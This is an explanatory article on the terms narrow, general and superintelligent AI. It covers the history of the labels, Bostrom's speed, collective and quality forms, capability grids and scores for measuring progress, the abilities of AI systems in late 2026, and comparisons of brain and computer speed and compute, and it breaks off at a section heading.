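# Artificial superintelligence as a third generation of AI, and whether to build it

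## What do narrow, general and superintelligent AI mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems for tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. Writers often sort these systems into three levels by how much they can do. Narrow AI does particular tasks. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all of them. Some authors call the levels generations, which makes superintelligence the third generation of AI. Whether to build it is now a political as well as a technical question, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same thing by "superintelligence".

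The usual example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. A narrow system can still be powerful. *AI as IA* (2025), a work on using AI to extend human thinking, counts Deep Blue as a "domain-specific" superintelligence, along with AlphaZero, the Google program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. Most narrow systems are less powerful. The blogger Tim Urban, in remarks reported by Knowledge at Wharton, gave the example of the music service Pandora, which can pick songs to suit a listener's taste but can't help with dating.

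General AI has no agreed example, but suppose a firm takes on an AI system as an office worker. In its first week, the system reconciles the accounts, answers customers' letters, learns some odd scheduling software from the manual and drafts a contract, each about as well as a competent person would. The contract is the real test of whether the system is general, because nobody prepared it for that branch of law. *New Horizons of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Surgery*, a 2024 review, likewise describes general AI as able to find solutions to unfamiliar tasks.

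A superintelligent system might, for example, plan cancer research better than the best oncologists, negotiate better than the best diplomats and design computer chips better than the best engineers, all by a wide margin. Any such example is somewhat misleading, because it lists things people already do. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised) points out that a superintelligence is by definition unpredictable to us, and compares dealing with one to negotiating with a more advanced civilization.

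Definitions also differ over whom the machine must outperform. Some authors compare it with the best individual human minds. Aguirre compares it with "collective human expertise", which is a considerably higher standard because a system could outperform every living mathematician individually and still know less than the profession as a whole.

### Where "third generation" comes from

The wording comes from "Siri, Siri, in my hand", a 2019 article in *Business Horizons* by Andreas Kaplan and Michael Haenlein, two business-school professors. They called narrow AI the first generation, general AI the second and superintelligence the third. Their school, ESCP, says the article sorts AI into types and "evolutionary stages" and weighs its potential and risks through cases from companies, governments and universities. Haenlein thinks anyone who wants to understand AI first has to systematise it,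 according to Tharawat Magazine's *Why so many businesses are missing the AI revolution*.

The three levels were in use before that. Urban (2015) explained them in *The AI Revolution*, on the blog Wait But Why. Within months, Muehlhauser (2015) wrote in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* that Urban's two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic in almost a decade. The levels have since appeared in official documents such as *Superintelligence* (Vallotton, 2025), a report for the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus that uses them to organise an assessment of where the technology is heading.

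Kaplan and Haenlein described their third generation as self-aware and conscious, but most later definitions don't require this. Vallotton requires only that the system exceed human cognitive abilities in all domains, and Aguirre's definition is also about capability alone. Some of the applied literature still includes self-awareness. The 2024 medical review expects a superintelligence to become aware that it exists, and *The Aspects of Artificial Intelligence in Different Phases*, a 2023 review of AI in the food supply chain, expects one to make humans redundant through "self-awareness, scientific creativity, social skills, and general wisdom". The last three items on that list match a definition of ability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 1998, to which self-awareness was later added.

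Intelligence is worth distinguishing from consciousness. A machine with no experiences could still outthink every scientist and general, and most of what people hope or fear from superintelligence would still follow. Outsiders can also test a machine's ability, at least in part, while there is no accepted test for whether it is conscious.

### How the terms arose

The idea of a machine that surpasses the best human minds is older than the current labels. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The paper is now best known for his further claim that such a machine could design still better machines. Good favoured building one, and he opened the abstract by claiming that human survival depends on its early construction.

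The term "artificial general intelligence" arose from a concern about war. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race, and he needed a name for AI that could replace people throughout an economy or an army. He defined it as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain" in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever an industrial or military job would otherwise need a human mind, such as managing a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious.

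Hardly anyone picked up the phrase, and a second group later came up with it independently. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". The title was too provocative because, as Goertzel put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for alternatives, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

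The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using a rival term, "strong AI", in contrast to "narrow AI", but Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which is an odd description of a chess program like Deep Blue, and philosophers were already using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel has never been fully happy with "general" either because, in his view, every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others.

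*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented the term as a name for a body of research that had lacked one. Like Gubrud, Goertzel and Pennachin used "general" to describe breadth, with no upper limit on ability. Gubrud wrote of systems that rival *or surpass* the brain, and Goertzel says the book was about capabilities "at the human level and beyond". AGI has a narrower meaning in schemes like Urban's, where it is a middle level, about as able as a person, with another level above it.

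The standard definition of that top level comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could be a digital computer, networked computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, a point Bostrom repeated in *FAQ* (1998), written for a mailing list. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a similar definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

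Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community, even though they do things no individual can. His reasons were that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. The emulated person in this example thinks faster but is no cleverer. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes a passage from the book in which an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon.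 At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over nine hundred years.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. For example, a hundred thousand copies of a good engineer might design an aircraft, each working on one part and passing the results along. This form suits problems that can be split into pieces and checked separately. Corporations come closer to it than to the other two forms, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains, but Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any present human group, so no existing company qualifies.

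Greater speed and greater numbers have different effects. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter of the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only slightly sooner than one would, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. The guide also notes that large organisations tend to be slower than their own members. A shop chain can stop a thief no faster than the employee nearest the door can, though head office may have spent months deciding where to put that employee.

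Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture. Bostrom defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", and compares it to the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee could not work out algebra even in a thousand years. Similarly, a quality superintelligence would understand things we never could, perhaps grasping the interactions of several thousand genes as easily as a person recognises a face. It is also the hardest form to measure, because thinking ten times as fast has a clear meaning but, as the guide notes, it is not obvious what thinking ten times as well would mean.

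Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is suited to at the outset. They share the same "indirect reach", because any one of them could in time develop the others. For example, an emulation with centuries of working time every day could use some of that time to design a better kind of mind.

### DARPA's three waves, and other counts

Narrow, general and superintelligent AI are often confused with DARPA's three waves of AI. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, defines the waves by technique. When it announced more than $2 billion for AI research, DARPA (2018) described a first wave, from the 1960s, of systems that follow rules written by experts, and a second, from the 1990s, of systems that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. It hoped to fund a third wave of systems with "contextual adaptation",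 the ability to recognise a new situation and adjust to it.

Testifying for DARPA before the US Senate, Highnam (2019) called tax-preparation software a first-wave success. A program that learns to recognise faces belongs to the second wave. Both are narrow AI. DARPA's third wave is also much more modest than a third generation in Kaplan and Haenlein's sense. In the announcement, DARPA spoke of turning computers from specialised tools into "partners in problem-solving" and did not mention computers surpassing the people they work with.

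Other authors number the generations differently. Nitzberg, Seppälä and Zysman, in *The hype has eclipsed the limitations of third-wave artificial intelligence*, use "3rd-generation AI" for the narrow machine-learning systems of their time, which they place far below general AI. *AI generations* proposes four generations, called information, agentic, physical and conscious AI, so its third generation is robotics. "Third generation" is therefore ambiguous on its own, and "superintelligence" is clearer.

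### How a language model works

Most of the current debate is about systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. There is disagreement over which of the three categories these systems belong to, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still class today's AI as narrow.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. An automated process called training sets these numbers. Defense Media Network describes training for a simpler network that names the animal in a photograph. An algorithm runs through a set of labelled photos, adjusting the weights slightly until the network gets each one right, and the trained network then also recognises dogs, cats and rabbits in pictures outside that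 set. *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, a primer for health professionals, describes language models as learning in a comparable way from statistical associations in text.

To train a model on text, software first splits the text into tokens, which are on average a little shorter than a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the parameters encode grammar, many facts and much of how people reason in writing. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a person or a program can score.

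To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the calculation. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. Information outside the window can affect the reply only if training has already stored it in the parameters or another program fetches it.

All this takes compute, or calculation, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication or one addition. In the simplest design, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. Training takes vastly more compute than a single reply because it involves processing trillions of tokens and calculating the adjustments to the parameters.

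A model that only answers questions becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and lets it run in a loop. The model's output starts an action, such as running code or opening a web page. The result goes back into the context window, and the model produces the next step towards its goal. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. This is difficult partly because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that were set by training and that no one chose individually, so an engineer can't read through it line by line as they could the rules in tax software.

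## Are these real stages, and where do today's systems fall?

The three-level scheme suggests that AI is first narrow, then general, then superintelligent. Part of that order is true by definition, because a system that far exceeds people at nearly every task also meets the standard for general AI, which is to match them at nearly every task. The definitions don't settle whether there will ever be a period when AI is only about as capable as a person at most tasks. Deep Blue fits the scheme awkwardly, because it beat the world chess champion but is still on the lowest level for lack of breadth.

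### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates two things that a single sequence of stages combines. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks over which it performs that well. The paper arranges the two as a grid, with software that is not AI at level 0 and five levels above it.

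| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
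| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be ASI) |

Narrow AI fills a whole column of this grid, from crude rule-based programs to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist can. Superintelligence is a single cell in the bottom corner. Most older definitions of AGI fit the Competent row best, though Morris and colleagues put OpenAI's definition (systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) two rows down, at Virtuoso. People may therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI even when they agree about what it can do.

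The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level or better on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. Being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required.

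The grid lacks a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues did not propose a test, and they declined to say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but short of 100%, since individual people are also uneven and we still call them generally intelligent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticize the grid for having five grades of performance but only two of generality, which treats breadth as all or nothing. They propose five grades of breadth, one of which requires mastery of most human cognitive domains.

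### AGI, ASI and the theoretical limit

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Google DeepMind, uses three terms. AGI is a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which corresponds to Competent AGI in the grid. ASI outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Universal AI is the theoretical limit of intelligence, which no real machine can reach.

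Genewein and colleagues set an unusually concrete standard for ASI. An ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The cut-off is 2010 because experts with modern tools could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Like Aguirre, they compare the machine with human experts collectively, while in Morris and colleagues' grid it only has to beat every person individually. A machine slightly better than the best human at everything would therefore be ASI in the grid, but might fall between AGI and ASI by Genewein and colleagues' standard.

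To show that all three terms refer to regions on one continuous scale, Genewein and colleagues use a formula from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter began from an informal idea, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols are easier than they look:

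- π is the agent, which can be anything that acts and receives feedback, such as a chess program or a person.
- μ is an environment together with the task it sets, for example a maze with a reward at the exit.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
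- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Suppose the shortest program for one environment is 10 bits long and the shortest for another is 20 bits. Their weights are about one in a thousand and one in a million, so equal success in the simpler environment adds about a thousand times as much to the score. Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that there are infinitely many environments and no way to give them all equal weight, so some weighting of this kind is unavoidable.

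Nobody can calculate the score exactly, and faster computers would not help. To find K for an environment, a researcher would have to take a program that produces it and show that no shorter program does the same. Some of the shorter programs run for a very long time, and some never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop (the halting problem). A researcher can therefore find a short program but cannot, in general, show that it is the shortest. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing K with a measure that favours environments a computer can calculate quickly, which makes approximation possible.

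A second difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's score requires choosing a reference machine to fix the language, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice "highly nontrivial". Two reasonable choices could rank the same pair of agents differently. Theorists often set this problem aside because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but an extra 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

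Universal AI is the agent with the highest possible score. Its formal version, AIXI, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, initially giving simpler ones a higher probability. It updates these probabilities as observations come in and chooses the actions with the greatest expected reward. No agent has a higher weighted average score across environments, though others can beat AIXI in particular ones. AIXI cannot be computed, so real systems could only approach its score without reaching it.

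Genewein and colleagues don't use the score to measure any actual machine. It is useful to them because it marks no boundary at human level, and their terms require only a large distance between AGI and ASI. Progress also looks gradual in the measurements available. On an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research institute, the record rose from about 147.5 in June 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026 in eight steps, none larger than about 3.2 points. The index gives no sign of a threshold that models crossed all at once, but this is weak evidence against stages because combining many tests can hide a sudden jump in one ability.

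### Is human intelligence general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human ability is a bad model for general intelligence, though it is the usual one. They say evolution shaped people for a limited set of tasks that mattered to survival, and that we feel general only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. Because he loses to software that is not particularly hard to write, they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess.

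Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this line of argument in December 2025, saying it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain ever has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

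Both sides seem to be right about different claims. People are not universal, but AGI in the grid only requires a machine to do the cognitive things people do, and that is a definite target even if "general" is a poor name for it. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) also starts from the premise that people are not universal, but it reserves "AGI" for a system that could learn anything that is efficiently learnable, and calls a machine limited to human domains "human-level AI". By that definition, general AI would already exceed human abilities.

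Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This has the advantage of not requiring a complete list of tasks, but it still requires some account of which tasks are useful, and they don't provide one.

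Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists will beat generalists. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem matters less if some problems are more likely than others, as in Legg and Hutter's weighting, where one agent does best on average. Their practical argument is stronger. A system with limited energy and capacity has to divide them among its tasks, and AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on one. Yet recent general-purpose models do well in fields as different as law and programming. Goldfeder and colleagues can answer that many such models send each query to specialised parts of a larger network, but the user still deals with one broad system.

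### Is a stage missing?

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, accepts the idea of stages and thinks the usual list leaves one out. The book concerns hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose and the system does not learn for itself, such as how large an adjustment to make at each step of training. Kriuk describes four stages:

1. Narrow systems have many such settings.
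2. Automated systems tune them with other programs, which have settings of their own.
3. Adaptive systems need no human settings for a new task.
4. General systems also form their own goals.

Kriuk proposes a formula for progress towards the third stage. A system's adaptivity is the share of a hand-tuned specialist's human settings that it does without, multiplied by its performance relative to the specialist. If the specialist needs 50 settings and the new system needs 5, it does without 90% of them. If it also performs 95% as well, its adaptivity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86 out of 1.

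Kriuk says that no system without human settings exists yet. The larger problem is that the index mostly measures how much human work a system needs rather than how much it can do. By Kriuk's own account, building and running a leading model in 2026 takes far more people than a narrow model took in 2016. If such a model can outperform the best mathematicians while depending on that labour, adaptivity is not a stage AI must pass through to reach high ability. It looks more like a third scale alongside performance and generality.

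### Scoring the abilities separately

Psychological tests for people offer another way to avoid the single ladder. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that draws on a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that reaches 100% is an AGI.

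OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 earned the full 10% each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7% for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and 4% for visual processing. Like GPT-4, it earned nothing for storing new long-term memories. A typical test is to tell the system something one day and ask about it the next.

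Hendrycks and colleagues warn that users can easily miss such a gap because the model's other strengths can hide it. Programmers, for example, paste a whole codebase into the context window each time, so the model appears to remember the project. That works for an afternoon's task but becomes expensive and unreliable over weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on their total score, since a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

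*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses the same weakness with a stricter score in which strong abilities can't make up for weak ones. Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) similarly combines ten measures of autonomous work using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, so a zero on any measure makes the whole result zero. That method would give GPT-5 a score of 0% on Hendrycks and colleagues' figures, whereas simple addition gives 57%. How close GPT-5 seems to AGI therefore depends on how the scores are combined.

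Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose measuring a system separately on ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, without combining the results into a total. They would plot each result against those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. This is still mainly a plan, because there are few good tests for several of the faculties, including learning.

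The comparison group also matters. The median adult in Burnell and colleagues' sample speaks little or no Japanese, while the grid would compare a translation program with people who translate Japanese, so the same program could be far above the first median and below the second.

### The systems of late 2026

By December 2026 AI systems had done things in mathematics that no person had managed. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI*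 that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Its success rate was therefore only about 9%, but the result is still clearly superhuman, because no mathematician has ever made progress on 372 research problems in one batch.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, each of which might take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers had first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The problems were well defined and had definite final answers, so the result is little evidence of whether the model can choose a question worth asking.

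Today's AI systems are similarly strong at software work. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another that found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers.

Results in the physical world are weaker. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave general-purpose models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Steering a robot is different from moving one's own body, and this result is impressive for a language model, but it is still far from the reliability that people expect of a warehouse worker. Beyond physical tasks, Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the clear limits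 of current models.

Today's systems don't fit well into any of the three categories, because each category assumes that a system's abilities are at roughly the same level, and theirs are uneven, or "jagged" as researchers call it. "Narrow" is a poor description of a model that can do physics, write software and steer a robot, even if most experts reportedly still use the word. Nor are these systems "general" under any definition that requires human-level ability across the whole range of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies Hendrycks and colleagues' definition to the systems of 2025 and concludes that they aren't general, because no well-educated adult has gaps as large as theirs. "Superintelligent" fits the best results in mathematics but not the systems as a whole.

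Announcements that AGI has arrived settle little, because today's systems are so uneven that one person can point to their strengths and another to their gaps without either being wrong about the facts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, made such an announcement about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang never defined the term, but also criticises Marcus for shifting to requirements that look more like superintelligence.

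A jagged profile can also be a safety problem. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. A label such as "Competent AGI" would not show this danger, because the danger depends on the order in which the system gained its abilities.

The unevenness also affects what the first AGI will be like. Suppose a system proves theorems better than any mathematician and programs better than 99% of programmers, but falls short of AGI because it can't remember last month's work. Once its developers raise its memory to the level of an average person, it has no gaps below human level, so it qualifies as AGI and is already superhuman at mathematics. Genewein and colleagues expect the first real AGI to be like this, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but lack breadth. Such a system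 would not necessarily be a superintelligence, since it might still be an average negotiator or a mediocre planner. But probably nobody will ever build an office system that does the accounts, letters and contracts all about as well as a competent person, and nothing much better than that.

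## How much faster than a brain can a computer think?

AI systems already outdo people at some tasks, and one long-standing reason to expect them to go much further is that electronic parts are faster than brain cells (neurons). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the best-known statement of this argument, from Bostrom's 2014 book. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second (2 GHz), which is ten million times as fast.

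Signals also travel faster in a computer. Nerve fibres carry them at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can exchange them as light, at up to 300 million metres per second. A nerve signal needs at least 0.8 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres, most of the width of a human brain, while light needs about a third of a nanosecond.

Bostrom uses this difference to explain why slow signals limit the size of a brain. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts of a brain and back within 10 milliseconds, each leg can take 5 milliseconds, in which time the fastest nerve signal covers 60 centimetres. A spherical brain of that width has a volume of about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly eighty times that of a human brain. In practice the limit is tighter, because many nerve fibres are much slower than 120 metres per second. An electronic system could meet the same deadline with a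 volume of about 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet, so a computer that fills a warehouse is far below this limit.

Ten milliseconds is a long time for a processor, though. At 2 GHz, light travels only 15 centimetres in one clock tick, whereas a nerve signal can travel 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds between two firings at 200 Hz. Parts that must communicate within one cycle therefore have to be closer together in a computer than in a brain. Engineers get round this by letting distant parts wait many ticks for each other, which works well for some calculations and badly for others.

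Slow neurons also limit how many steps a brain can take one after another. Bostrom estimates that anything a person does in under a second, such as recognising a friend's face, uses not much more than a hundred steps in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at the same time. That suits recognising faces, but it is little help with a long calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. Bostrom notes that many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split up. In the same passage, he wrote that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers in 2014, and he did not conclude that those computers thought ten million times faster than people.

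### Why clock speed is not thinking speed

One tick of a computer's clock does much less than one firing of a neuron, and some versions of the speed argument allow for this. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building superintelligence, consider the possibility that matching one neural operation takes a thousand transistor operations. If transistors switch a billion times a second and neurons fire a hundred times a second, the machine would still be ten thousand times faster than the brain.

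An allowance of a thousand is much too small for language models. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from about 2024, describes the delays in Nvidia's A100, a chip for running AI models. Its clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second. Reaching the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and the next nearest 200 to 350. A language model mostly multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers). The chip needs about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use most of its capacity.

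A large model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second. In those 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times, and a neuron at its peak rate could fire four times.

The computer looks faster relative to the brain if we count steps instead of tokens. Two hundred matrix multiplications in 20 milliseconds is 10,000 steps a second, compared with the hundred or so that Bostrom attributes to the brain. The resulting ratio of about a hundred is very rough, because a matrix multiplication and a round of neural firing are different kinds of step, but it is more relevant to thinking than the ratio of clock speeds.

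The limit of 50 tokens a second applies to each text separately, because every token depends on the ones before it. The same chip can work on many texts at once, which raises its total output without making any one chain of reasoning faster.

Part of the delay comes from moving data, a problem older than language models. Birkoben and Kohlstedt (2022) explain in *MATTER & MIND MATTER* that processor clocks sped up much more than memory did over several decades, and that moving data now often takes more time than calculating with it.

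Different hardware could be much faster. In a reply to the post, an engineer who works on AI chips said that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in a neural network could run about a million times faster than a brain. The engineer estimated that such a machine would need about 310,000 times the silicon in an H100, the successor to the A100, to run a model with 175 billion parameters. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon earns more as slower hardware shared by many users. The post's author also objected that signals would take too long to cross such a large machine. Bostrom's ratio is therefore better read as a distant upper limit for electronics than as a description of any existing AI system.

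### How much the brain computes

Because the brain does so much in parallel, the total amount of calculation per second is a better basis for comparison than the speed of a single part. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four ways of estimating this total, drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts. The method Carlsmith trusted most, which starts from the brain's mechanisms, multiplies the number of signals that pass between neurons each second by the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of each one. For example, 10^14 connections that each carry one signal a second, at ten operations per signal, come to 10^15 FLOP per second.

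A second method takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper bound. The fourth, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information moves inside the brain.

Carlsmith found it plausible that a computer would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to match the brain. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also assumed that the computer already had the right software and enough fast memory, and warned that the software might be very hard to create.

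Hardware had reached this range by 2020. A chip costing about $10,000 could then do about 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10^17. An H100 does about 10^15, Carlsmith's middle figure. Yet when the H100 appeared in 2022, no program running on a single one could do everything a person can, which supports his warning about software.

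The brain's clearest advantage is energy efficiency. It runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on 700, so at Carlsmith's middle figure the brain is 35 times as efficient. This ratio depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain does. At 10^17 FLOP per second the brain would be about 3,500 times as efficient as the chip, while at 10^13 the chip would be about three times as efficient as the brain. Either way, electricity for one H100 costs about seven cents an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so power is a serious constraint only for a company running many chips.

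Hardware comparisons also go out of date quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. At that rate, a dollar in 2026 buys about eleven times as much compute as it did when Carlsmith wrote. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective compute, which includes the effects of higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year.

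*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* proposes comparing the total computing power of the world's AI with that of all its people. Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP per second, the output of eight billion H100s. If AI overtook that total, it would matter a great deal for the amount of thinking that machines could do, even if no single machine thought faster than a person.

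### Words per minute

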